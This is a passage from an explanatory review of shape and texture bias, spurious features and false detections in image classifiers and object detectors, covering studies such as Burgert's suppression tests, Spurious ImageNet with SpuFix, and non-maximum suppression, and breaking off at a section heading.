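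"Shape bias" is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either shapes or textures. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%, although the second recognises ten times as many of both. Kim and colleagues add that the test has led to opposite conclusions about which preference goes with higher accuracy. Higher accuracy goes with a preference for texture among versions of ResNet-50 with different training, but with a preference for shape among different architectures with the same training. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that the test is unreliable, but both patterns could be real, since they concern different sets of networks.

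The REFINED-BIAS test has 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as clock and hourglass, appear only as shapes, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, only as textures. A network's score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all its answers, so a correct label in second place counts as a half. On this test, texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures.

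The new test measures how well a network can recognise a category from a single cue. Each picture contains only one cue, so an even split does not refute the idea that networks favour texture when both cues are present. The split also depends on the categories. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose distinctive shapes and distinctive textures, so the result does not show which cue would decide the label of a leopard, which has both.

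### Removing one cue at a time

The cue that decides a network's answer when cues conflict may not be necessary for ordinary recognition. A photograph of an elephant normally contains both the skin and the trunk, so a network that goes by the skin when the two disagree might still recognise the elephant without it. A network might also need a cue that it doesn't usually go by in a conflict. Burgert and colleagues therefore distinguish preference, which is the cue a network goes by in a conflict, from reliance, which they measure by the accuracy the network loses when a cue is weakened.

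The study used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and tested four changes: the 3-by-3 shuffle to disrupt global shape, the 6-by-6 shuffle to disrupt local shape, the edge-preserving filter to reduce texture, and greyscale to remove colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of category names. A network's answer counted as correct if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

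| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| **Convolutional networks** | | | | |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
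| EfficientNetV2 | 92.6% | 42.3% | 89.7% | 95.7% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% | 43.7% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| **Vision transformers** | | | | |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with weaker texture and 83% with the global shape disrupted, but only 28% after the finer shuffling. People were also most affected by the finer shuffling, but they kept 76% of their accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. They suggest that this reliance on local shape may have looked like texture bias in the conflict test.

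The 28% figure reflects the loss of both global and local shape, because the finer shuffling destroys both. Since the coarser shuffling reduced accuracy by only 17%, most of the additional loss probably comes from breaking up the parts. The threshold of 0.5 also makes the drop look larger. When the highest-scoring category counts as the answer instead, the figure is 36%.

Shuffling also adds straight edges where the tiles meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the same edges onto otherwise unchanged photographs. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on these pictures and 0.07 on shuffled ones, so the edges can't account for the whole drop. But with a 4-by-4 grid, the ResNet-50 with newer training scored almost the same with the edges alone (0.87) as after shuffling (0.84). The added lines also interrupt the object's contours, so this check can't completely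 separate the effect of the edges from the effect of disrupting the object's shape.

The results also depend on which photographs are used. Burgert and colleagues chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and sorted them into broad categories such as dog and bird. When they tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with weaker texture and 24% after the finer shuffling. The order of importance was the same, but texture mattered more than it had with the chosen pictures, perhaps because many ImageNet classes are breeds and species that differ in their coats. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The network relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebra, spider's web and stone wall.

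Burgert and colleagues found a much stronger reliance on texture in networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs, where the categories include fields and residential areas. For many medical images, colour mattered most. They used the same architecture, ResNet-50, each time, so whether it relies more on texture, shape or colour depends on what distinguishes the categories in its training pictures.

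### Did both changes do equal damage?

A large drop in accuracy after shuffling could mean that the network relies heavily on shape, or that shuffling ruins a picture more thoroughly than smoothing does. Burgert and colleagues' measurements give some reason to suspect the second explanation. Shuffling on a 6-by-6 grid reduced their measure of shape to 18% of its original value, while smoothing reduced their measure of texture to 52%.

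Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. (This is not the team of Jiang, Khorram and Li, who counted sets of patches.) They point out that the two measures have no common scale. Moving a picture sideways by five pixels greatly reduces the measure of shape, because the edges no longer line up with the original, although the object is just as easy for people to recognise.

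They propose to measure instead how much harder a change makes it to tell the categories apart. A fixed program that is not a neural network converts every picture into a list of numbers describing its colours and patterns at several scales. A second step finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the original photographs. In the resulting space, each picture is a point. The separability J is the spread between the centres of the categories divided by the spread of the pictures around their own centres. The Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI, is

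SDI = 1 − J_suppressed / J_clean.

For example, if J were 4 for the originals and 1 for the blurred versions, the SDI would be 0.75. An SDI of 0 means that a change has left the categories as separable as before. Two very different changes with the same SDI have done about the same damage by this measure, so researchers can compare how much accuracy a network keeps under each.

Jiang and colleagues altered 800 photographs in two ways, each at many strengths. They weakened texture with an ordinary blur and disrupted shape with a distortion that bends the picture as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under the blur than under the distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert's group had found.

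Besides matching the damage, Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with bending, and the edge-preserving filter with a blur. Even before matching, with each change at one fixed setting, four of the five networks kept less accuracy under the blur than under the bending. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% under the blur and 72.3% under the bending. The new operations may therefore explain the reversal just as well as the matching does. Separating the two explanations would require putting Burgert's shuffled and filtered pictures on the SDI scale and comparing the same networks again.

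The two operations also separate texture from shape in different places. Bending a photograph of a rose changes its outline but leaves the edge of each petal continuous, while the 6-by-6 shuffle cuts through the petals. Jiang and colleagues show that bending greatly reduces the standard measures of shape, but they also argue that those measures fall when a picture merely moves by five pixels. Blurring weakens small contours along with the surface. In Burgert and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary blur left 66% of the shape measure, and the edge-preserving filter left 80%.

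The SDI depends on the program that describes the pictures. If that program is more sensitive to bending than to blurring, two changes with the same SDI may not harm a neural network equally. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, networks, photographs and descriptions they used, although three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends.

Together, the two studies support the conclusion that convolutional networks lose a lot of accuracy when an image loses its small-scale detail, and less when its parts are intact but rearranged. This conclusion is more modest than either study's headline. Whether the detail counts as "texture" or "local shape" depends partly on the operation that removes it.

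### Architecture or training?

The two versions of ResNet-50 in the suppression test have the same architecture but were trained differently. The older one learned from ImageNet for 100 passes through the data, with only random cropping and mirroring of the images. The newer one learned for 600 passes, with much more varied alterations. The newer training raised the accuracy kept after fine shuffling from 28% to 62%, which is good evidence that heavy reliance on local shape is not built into convolutional networks.

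Better training in general doesn't guarantee this, however. EfficientNet also learned from about 300 million additional pictures but kept only 24%. Burgert and colleagues suggest that some architectures may be more prone to such reliance or may lack the capacity to avoid it. They also mention a simpler possibility, that some kinds of augmentation resemble the test.

Their lists of training settings fit this possibility. CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, creates straight edges and interrupted contours, as shuffling does. The eight of the 12 networks listed as trained with CutMix kept the most accuracy after fine shuffling, from 43.7% to 75.8%. The other four kept between 21.7% and 42.3%. This is only a correlation, since the networks differ in many other ways and Burgert and colleagues had no complete record of the settings and assembled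 them from several sources. Still, a network could do well on shuffled pictures because it has learned to tolerate cut edges, without learning anything more about whole objects.

Comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers have a similar problem. In the suppression test, ViT did about as well as the ResNet-50 with newer training, which Burgert and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that transformers naturally rely more on shape. Swin, DeiT and CLIP did better, and CLIP came closest to people. But these four transformers have about 87 million weights each, while none of the convolutional networks has more than about 30 million. CLIP also learned from 400 million captioned pictures, so its training data may matter more than its architecture.

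Jiang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for transformers. At the fixed settings, their five transformers kept an average of 83.6% under the blur and 84.2% under the distortion, compared with 68.3% and 72.3% for the convolutional networks. This advantage under both conditions suggests that the transformers were more robust overall, not simply that they relied more on shape and less on texture. There were exceptions among the transformers, such as DeiT3, which kept 93.5% under the blur but only 85.3% under the distortion.

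Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, and found that methods meant to encourage the use of shape did raise the preference for shape on their test. They then compared different architectures with the same training. Swin and CMT, two transformers that combine information from neighbouring patches before combining distant ones, recognised shapes better than the original ViT did. Training and architecture therefore both matter, and the ability to connect distant patches can't by itself explain any advantage transformers have as a group.

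No study here supports the strongest version of the claim, that a convolutional network's architecture forces it to go by texture. Geirhos and colleagues themselves rejected it in 2018, when they attributed the reliance on texture to ImageNet. Researchers still disagree about how much each part of the training contributes, and about whether the tests measure a change in the cues a network uses or only its familiarity with altered pictures.

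### What this means for objects that are not there

Texture and local shape can both be present without the object. If a network goes by texture, a fleece rug could raise its score for sheep and velvet could raise its score for roses. If it goes by local shape, false detections would likely come from fragments with the right contours, such as a pile of loose petals. Only a network that required the whole arrangement of parts would avoid both kinds of error, and it could still report a rose when shown a rose-shaped lamp. The dispute is therefore more about which pictures cause false detections than about whether they occur.

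The suppression tests show which cues a network needs in order to recognise an object that is present. A false detection depends on which cues are enough for the network to report an object that is absent, and these can be completely different. As an invented example, suppose two networks each report a sheep whenever the score for "sheep" reaches 6.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from fleece | 4 | 7 |
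| Score from the contours of ears and legs | 4 | 7 |
| Real sheep | 8, reported | 14, reported |
| Real sheep with its texture removed | 4, missed | 7, reported |
| Fleece rug | 4, not reported | 7, reported |

Network A stops detecting the sheep when its texture is removed, so a suppression test would show that the network relies heavily on texture. Yet it does not detect a sheep in a picture of a rug. Network B still detects the sheep without its texture, so the test would show no reliance on texture, but it also detects a sheep in the picture of the rug. Good results for ConvNeXtV2 or CLIP in the suppression test could mean either that the network combines several cues and requires most of them, or that it accepts any one of them.

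The conflict test is closer to the problem of false detections, because a network that answers "elephant" for a cat shape filled with elephant skin has detected an object that isn't there. Kim and colleagues' figure of 21% on the full list of labels is more useful here, since a deployed classifier chooses between more than two answers. But the figure is an average over pictures in which the texture was often hard to recognise and competed with another object's contours, so we can infer little from it about textures that appear without a competing shape.

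Kim and colleagues used pictures that contain only texture or only shape, so the two cues don't compete. Convolutional networks' first answer was correct for an average of 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes. This is direct evidence that either cue can be enough by itself, at least in categories chosen because the cue identifies them well. But a picture of strawberry texture may contain recognisable strawberries, and then the label isn't wrong. Measuring how often a network reports fruit that isn't there would require pictures of cloth or wallpaper with a similar pattern.

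Burgert and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Flowers102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and it kept comparatively high accuracy even after severe shuffling. They suggest that such networks rely on texture or colour instead when shape is badly damaged. A network like this might well identify a rose from scattered pieces of its surface. But every photograph in the set shows a flower, so the network only had to distinguish one kind of flower from another, and the result can't show how it would respond to a piece of red silk.

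## When is a pattern alone enough to trigger a label in an ordinary photograph?

Filled silhouettes and shuffled photographs reveal which cues a network uses, but few people will give such pictures to an image recogniser. A more direct test uses unaltered photographs that contain the suspected pattern but not the object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for such photographs across all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

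A feature is called spurious if it often appears with a class and the network treats it as evidence for that class, even though it can appear without the object. Using such a feature can be harmless, since people also use context to become more certain of what they see. It is harmful if the feature alone can make the network give the label when the object is absent.

In a "class extension", the network applies a label to pictures outside the class, such as "hummingbird" to a picture of a bird feeder. This doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on the usual test pictures, so a developer may notice it only after people start using the system. A "shared feature" appears with two classes, but more often with one of them. In ImageNet, jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and networks label many of the fountains "fireboat".

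### Splitting a score into parts

To find harmful features, Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small, deliberate changes in the pixels. Just before it computes its class scores, this network describes each picture x with 2,048 numbers, φ_1(x) to φ_2048(x). The logit for class k is

f_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k,

where w_kj are the weights for that class and b_k is a constant. Across the training photographs of hummingbirds, many of the products w_kj φ_j(x) rise and fall together, for example when a feeder is in the picture. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds such joint variations. Neuhaus and colleagues applied it to each class separately and rewrote the logit as

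f_k(x) = m_k + Σ_l α_l(x).

Here m_k is the average logit over the class's training photographs, and α_l(x) is the amount that component l adds or subtracts for picture x.

As an invented example, suppose the average logit for "rose" is 10, and one component responds to petals and another to vases. In a photograph of an empty vase, the petal component subtracts 8 and the vase component adds 4, so the logit is 6. If the next-highest class has a logit of 5, the network labels the photograph "rose", which it would not do without the 4 added by the vase component.

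Real components come without names, so people have to work out what each one responds to. For each component, a program started from a plain grey picture and changed its pixels, within a fixed limit, to make α_l as large as possible. With an ordinary network this produces meaningless noise, but with a network given adversarial training it usually produces something recognisable. For one hummingbird component, the resulting picture showed a feeder but no bird.

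For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components that varied most and kept the ten whose generated pictures gave the highest confidence in the class. A machine-learning researcher then looked at each generated picture, the five training photographs with the largest α_l, and heatmaps of the areas that mattered most. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

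That number depends on the criteria. In an earlier search, Singla and Feizi counted 630 features in 357 classes, but they looked for any spurious feature, not only those that might trigger a label alone. They also missed the hummingbird feeder.

### Feeders, graffiti and leaves

To test whether a suspicious component leads to errors on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million photographs in Open Images by α_l and examined the 625 highest-ranked ones that their network had given the class label. They kept a photograph if the object was absent and three ordinary networks also gave it that label. Between 77 and 179 photographs passed in each of the classes they studied most closely.

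The fewest photographs passed for "hummingbird", and many of those showed red flowers. Open Images has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, so the team also searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for them. A feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%. Feeders also have parts that imitate flowers, which may be why one component responds to both. Some of the photographs showed bees on a feeder, and the networks labeled them "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

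The harmful feature is graffiti for "freight car" and foliage, particularly eucalyptus, for "koala". One of the photographs mislabelled "koala" shows a grasshopper among leaves.

Graffiti is a surface pattern, because it is paint on the side of the object and can also appear on a wall. Feeders, flowers and eucalyptus trees are things that appear alongside the animal, like the empty vase in the rose example. But a network may recognise these things by their surfaces. Leaves filling a photograph form a texture, although it belongs to the tree rather than the koala, and a network might detect red flowers by their colour, their petal edges or both. The photographs show that the feature is enough to produce the label, but not which cue inside the feature the network uses. None of these three classes is like the leopard-print sofa, where the pattern resembles the animal's own coat.

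Neuhaus and colleagues also used an image generator to add a feature to existing photographs while changing little else. When they added graffiti but no recognisable part of a freight car, the label changed to "freight car". This is weaker evidence than the unaltered photographs, because the procedure also altered the picture directly to raise the classifier's confidence in that class. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) later used a similar idea to produce new test pictures from a few examples, and several classifiers mislabelled them.

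### How the networks compare

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet to compare networks. It covers 100 features, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per feature. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the feature but not the object, and at least two of the four networks gave it the wrong label.

The score is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that the network gives the class a higher probability in a random ImageNet test photograph of that class than in a random one of these photographs. A score of 1 means that this always happens, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For "flagpole", where the feature is a US flag, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.279. In about 72% of pairs, it therefore gave "flagpole" a higher probability in the photograph of a flag without a pole than in the test photograph.

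The table shows the average over all 100 classes. ImageNet-1k is the usual version, and ImageNet-21k is larger, with about 21,000 classes. The last column gives the score after a correction called SpuFix.

| Network | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1k | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
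| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-L, CLIP | Captioned pictures, then 1k | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
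| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The network used to find the features has the lowest score, which is partly expected because it was also used to choose the photographs. But another adversarially trained ResNet-50, which was not used to choose them, scored only 0.651. Among ordinary networks trained on ImageNet-1k, neither accuracy nor architecture predicts the score well. ConvNeXt-L is more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 but scores lower, perhaps because the smaller ConvNeXt-B was one of the four networks used to choose the photographs.

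Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helps more consistently. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network must learn to tell them apart from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. A ViT-B scored 0.931 with its original ImageNet-21k labels and 0.917 after further training on the 1,000 classes. Separate labels can't fully explain the improvement, though, because networks that first learned from captioned pictures reach similar scores.

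A network can have a high AUC and still make many false detections. Suppose a network gives every photograph of a quill a 99% probability of showing one, and every page of handwriting 80%. Its AUC would be a perfect 1, but it would still label every page "quill". ConvNeXt-L comes close to this after training on ImageNet-21k. Its AUC for "quill" is 0.93, yet it gives that label to 71% of the handwriting photographs according to the paper's text, or 76% according to a caption. For "puck", its AUC is 0.69, and it gives the label to every one of the test photographs, which show ice hockey players. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck looks like, because the puck is tiny or invisible in the training pictures.

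The comparison ends with networks available in 2023. *SpurLens* (2025) used the same 100 classes to test multimodal models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o mini, and the DASH search looked for similar errors in vision-language models. *SpurLens* uses a different measure, so its results can't be added to the table. It is still unknown how a classifier from 2025 or 2026 would score.

### Why there is no everyday error rate

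Neuhaus and colleagues looked for photographs in which the feature was strong and kept those that networks got wrong. Any network similar to the ones used for this selection is bound to do badly on these photographs, so the 71% figure for the handwriting photographs does not apply to handwriting in general.

The everyday error rate would also depend on what people photograph. If one picture in 10,000 showed a feeder without a bird, and a network labeled 60% of those pictures "hummingbird", the error would affect six pictures in 100,000. A shop that sells feeders would see the error far more often, because more of its pictures would show feeders without birds.

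The study includes 30 photographs that people collected without using a network to select them, ten each of feeders, canals lined with buildings, and US flags. The ResNet-50 with adversarial training labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canals "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". These results give a better estimate of the error rate for photographs that contain the feature. But the sample is small, the team already knew there was a problem with these three classes, and the network gets only 57% of ordinary test photographs right.

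### Subtracting the feature from the score

Once people have identified a harmful component, a program can remove its contribution. SpuFix changes the logit to

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ_{l in S_k} max(α_l(x), 0),

where S_k is the set of spurious components for class k. It subtracts only positive contributions, so a component can still lower the score but can no longer raise it. In the rose example, the photograph of the empty vase loses the 4 points that the vase had added. Its logit falls from 6 to 2, below the next class, and the network no longer reports a rose. A photograph of a real rose in the same vase might start at 15 and fall to 11, which would still be enough.

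The correction needs no retraining or new labels. For the network in which the features were found, it raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and improved 95 of the 100 classes. The AUC for "bookshop", where the feature is a shopfront, rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Accuracy on the usual test fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues consider part of this loss an improvement, because in classes such as "puck" the object is often missing from the cropped test pictures, and the network had relied on the feature to label them correctly.

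The team used α_l to choose the photographs, and SpuFix works by cutting α_l, so it could be expected to do well on them. The 30 photographs collected separately are therefore a useful check. On these, SpuFix reduced the number of wrong labels from six to three for feeders, from eight to four for canals and from seven to none for flags.

To apply SpuFix to another network, a program finds the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with α_l over the class's training photographs, and removes the positive part of that direction. The gains are mostly small: ConvNeXt-L's score rose from 0.803 to 0.819 and BEiT-L's from 0.921 to 0.927, with almost no change in accuracy. All these scores concern features that people had already found, and SpuFix does not correct the ones they missed.

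### When the object is small

A background may be enough to trigger a label when the object, like a puck, takes up little of the training photographs, because the surroundings then give a network much more to learn from. *Hard ImageNet* identified 15 ImageNet classes with especially strong spurious cues and found that their objects were smaller and less central than those in a comparison set.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested this by replacing objects in ImageNet photographs with plausible background. ConvNeXt-Base still often gave the original label in classes such as snorkel, bobsled, volleyball and gondola. The model tended to keep more of its accuracy on classes with small, off-centre objects, but the correlation was weak.

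They then pasted the objects back at different sizes, either onto their own background or onto one from another photograph. When the pasted rectangle filled a quarter of the picture, a ResNet-50 got 65.9% right on the original backgrounds and 46.6% on the random ones. When it filled a sixteenth, the network got 38.6% and 8.7% right. Small objects are harder to recognise on any background, but changing the background also made a much larger relative difference at the smaller size. The object's size affected accuracy far more than its position did. We can't tell from accuracy alone what the network reported instead, although Fatima and colleagues show one goldfish whose label changed to "sea lion" when they shrank it.

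### Confident labels from scattered pixels

Before anyone collected photographs of feeders without birds, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied the question by deleting most of a picture. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, they repeatedly masked the pixels that mattered least to a network's confidence, stopping when masking more would have pushed that confidence below a set threshold. They call it "overinterpretation" when a network confidently labels an image based on pixels in which people can see nothing meaningful.

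On CIFAR-10, the set of small animal and vehicle pictures, the networks needed less than 5% of the pixels on average to reach 99% confidence. With only 5% of the pixels left, they were about as accurate as on the full pictures. Four people who saw pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels labeled 19.2% of them correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, a convolutional network called Inception v3 needed 9.14% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. In a photograph of a pizza, many of these pixels were on the plate and the table. In one of a giant panda, they included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

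Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the remaining pixels were concentrated near the borders. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but a border pixel isn't always background. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) divided each picture into 196 squares and found that the box around the object covers more than 160 of them in a large share of ImageNet's validation set.

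The pizza was also in the original photograph, so the label was right. Photographs of empty plates would test whether plates and tables make the network report a pizza that isn't there. The pixels may not affect other networks the way feeders do. Pixels chosen for one ResNet-18 let that network classify 94.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but a second ResNet-18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified 25.8% correctly from the same pixels.

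However, new networks could learn from the remaining pixels. Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet when trained and tested on pictures that kept only 10% of their pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels carry real statistical signals in the data set, so the fault isn't only in the networks. But the new networks may instead have learned from the positions of the gaps. The network that chose the pixels had seen the whole picture, so those positions may reveal its answer.

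On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found that wrong answers depended on fewer pixels than right ones, which would make a small pixel set a warning sign. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found the opposite in all 15 networks they compared on ImageNet. Those networks needed between 5% and 25% of the picture on average, and more when the answer was wrong. The two studies used different pictures and different rules. Carter's group required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly's required only that the top label stay the same, however low its confidence. Kelly and colleagues also cite earlier results in which the pixels found by their method almost always lay inside the object's outline or overlapped it.

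Carter and colleagues found that averaging several networks, or randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels in training and testing, increased the number of pixels needed to trigger a label. They consider this a partial remedy because they assume that larger sets of pixels contain more that people would recognise.

### Photographs selected for being difficult

While the object is always absent in *Spurious ImageNet*, a slightly older collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs in which a familiar object is clearly present but networks report something else. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and kept only those that two ResNet-50s both misclassified. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, of which both networks misclassified 8,925. Limiting repeated kinds of error reduced these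 to 1,452, and people picked 80 of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described some common errors. Networks seemed to rely too heavily on colour and texture in photographs of dragonflies. They associated feeders with hummingbirds, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, and snow with shovels. One photograph was labelled "banana" with high confidence but was labelled correctly after its colours were changed, which is good evidence that colour caused that error. Most of the other explanations come from looking at photographs and heatmaps, so they are tentative.

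Another result makes it unlikely that a preference for texture explains most of these failures. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A images correctly. Training on pictures repainted in artistic styles, which had made a ResNet-50 favour shape in the cue-conflict test, raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. Changes in architecture helped more. By 2021, the larger of two versions of DeiT had reached 28.2%, compared with an estimated 90% for people.

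The object's position also affects these scores. Fatima and colleagues report that Taesiri's group later tried many zoomed-in crops of such pictures and got the highest accuracy from crops at the centre. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from how much of the frame the object fills, as with the pasted goldfish.

A companion set, ImageNet-O, is closer to the problem of absent objects. Its 2,000 photographs show things outside the 1,000 classes, so any label a network gives is wrong. One shows a Tyrannosaurus rex, for which the nearest available class is triceratops. Hendrycks and colleagues chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence, then tested whether low confidence could separate them from ordinary ones. Guessing would score about 16.7% and perfect separation 100%. A ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and the larger DeiT 24.8%. As with the feeders, selecting photographs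 this way makes the scores much worse than they would be on a random sample of unfamiliar pictures.

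## Why do object detectors draw boxes around absent things?

Unlike a softmax classifier, which must give every picture a label, an object detector can return an empty list. Developers train detectors to box objects from their list of classes and ignore everything else. Detectors still report absent objects, partly because they check so many places. They usually make about 1,000 predictions per picture (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025, *FindMeIfYouCan*), and a single prediction that scores too highly produces a false detection.

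### From a picture to boxes

A detector computes feature maps as a classifier does, but it keeps the positions and scores many candidate boxes separately instead of averaging the maps over the whole picture. YOLO detectors lay a grid over the picture and predict boxes and class scores at every grid position in one step. Faster R-CNN, an older design, takes two steps. A small network first gives each of a dense set of standard boxes an "objectness" score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. A second network then uses the features inside each of the best boxes to score every class and "background".

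*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that both steps can let through boxes around absent objects. The first step ranks the boxes by score and passes a fixed number to the second step, however low their scores. Even in a photograph of an empty field, it therefore passes on the most object-like patches.

At the end of the second step, the usual procedure ignores the background score. Suppose a box gets 0.6 for background, 0.3 for car and 0.1 for everything else. By these scores, the box most likely contains no object, but the program reports a car because 0.3 is above a threshold of 0.25. When Wu and colleagues discarded every box whose highest score was for background, the share of reported boxes that were correct rose from 54% to 70% on everyday photographs, but the share of real objects that the detector found fell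 from 70% to 65%.

After scoring, the program drops all boxes below the threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so most detectors then apply non-maximum suppression. This procedure keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes with the same label that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next-highest box that is left. It measures overlap as intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

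IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B).

For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67, so with a limit of 0.5, non-maximum suppression deletes the one with the lower score. This procedure compares boxes only with one another and doesn't check them against the image, so a false detection remains unless a higher-scoring box overlaps it by more than the limit.

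DETR, a transformer detector, and its faster relative RT-DETR do not need this step. They use a fixed number of "queries", often between 100 and 300. Each query collects information from the picture and the other queries, then produces either one box or a "no object" result. During training, a matching procedure pairs each labelled object with exactly one query and penalises any other query that reports the same object, so the network learns not to produce duplicates. YOLOv10, a recent grid detector, uses similar training for the same purpose. Learning to avoid duplicates does not change how much evidence a detector needs to report an object.

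### A curtain with 24 roses

A repeated pattern can produce repeated false detections. Suppose a curtain has 24 printed tiles with gaps between them, and the folds drawn on each tile look somewhat like a rose. A detector gives each tile a score of 0.6 for "rose", which is above the threshold of 0.5. Several boxes may surround each tile at first, and suppression reduces them to one. But boxes on different tiles do not overlap, so their IoU is 0, suppression keeps all 24, and the program reports 24 roses in a room that has none.

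Suppression cannot prevent this, because 24 real roses in a flower bed could produce the same boxes. A transformer detector could in principle use the regular spacing as a clue, since its queries exchange information, but it would have to learn to do so from training pictures in which printed flowers are not labeled as flowers.

One tile that weakly resembles an object is enough for a detector to draw a box, whereas in a network that only averages, the resemblance has to cover most of the image to produce a false detection. When more tiles resemble the object, the detector draws more boxes, but the confidence for each box does not increase.

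The 24 boxes are weaker evidence that the room contains at least one rose than they may appear, because their errors are not independent. The tiles carry the same pattern, and the network applies the same weights to each. If the errors were independent and each box had a 40% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were wrong would be less than one in three billion. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would remove all 24 boxes at once. On a real curtain, folds and shadows would make the scores vary, and only some tiles would pass the threshold. The same caution about repeated detections applies to a box that reappears from one video frame to the next, which a car's tracking software may treat as confirmation.

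### False alarms that look right to the detector

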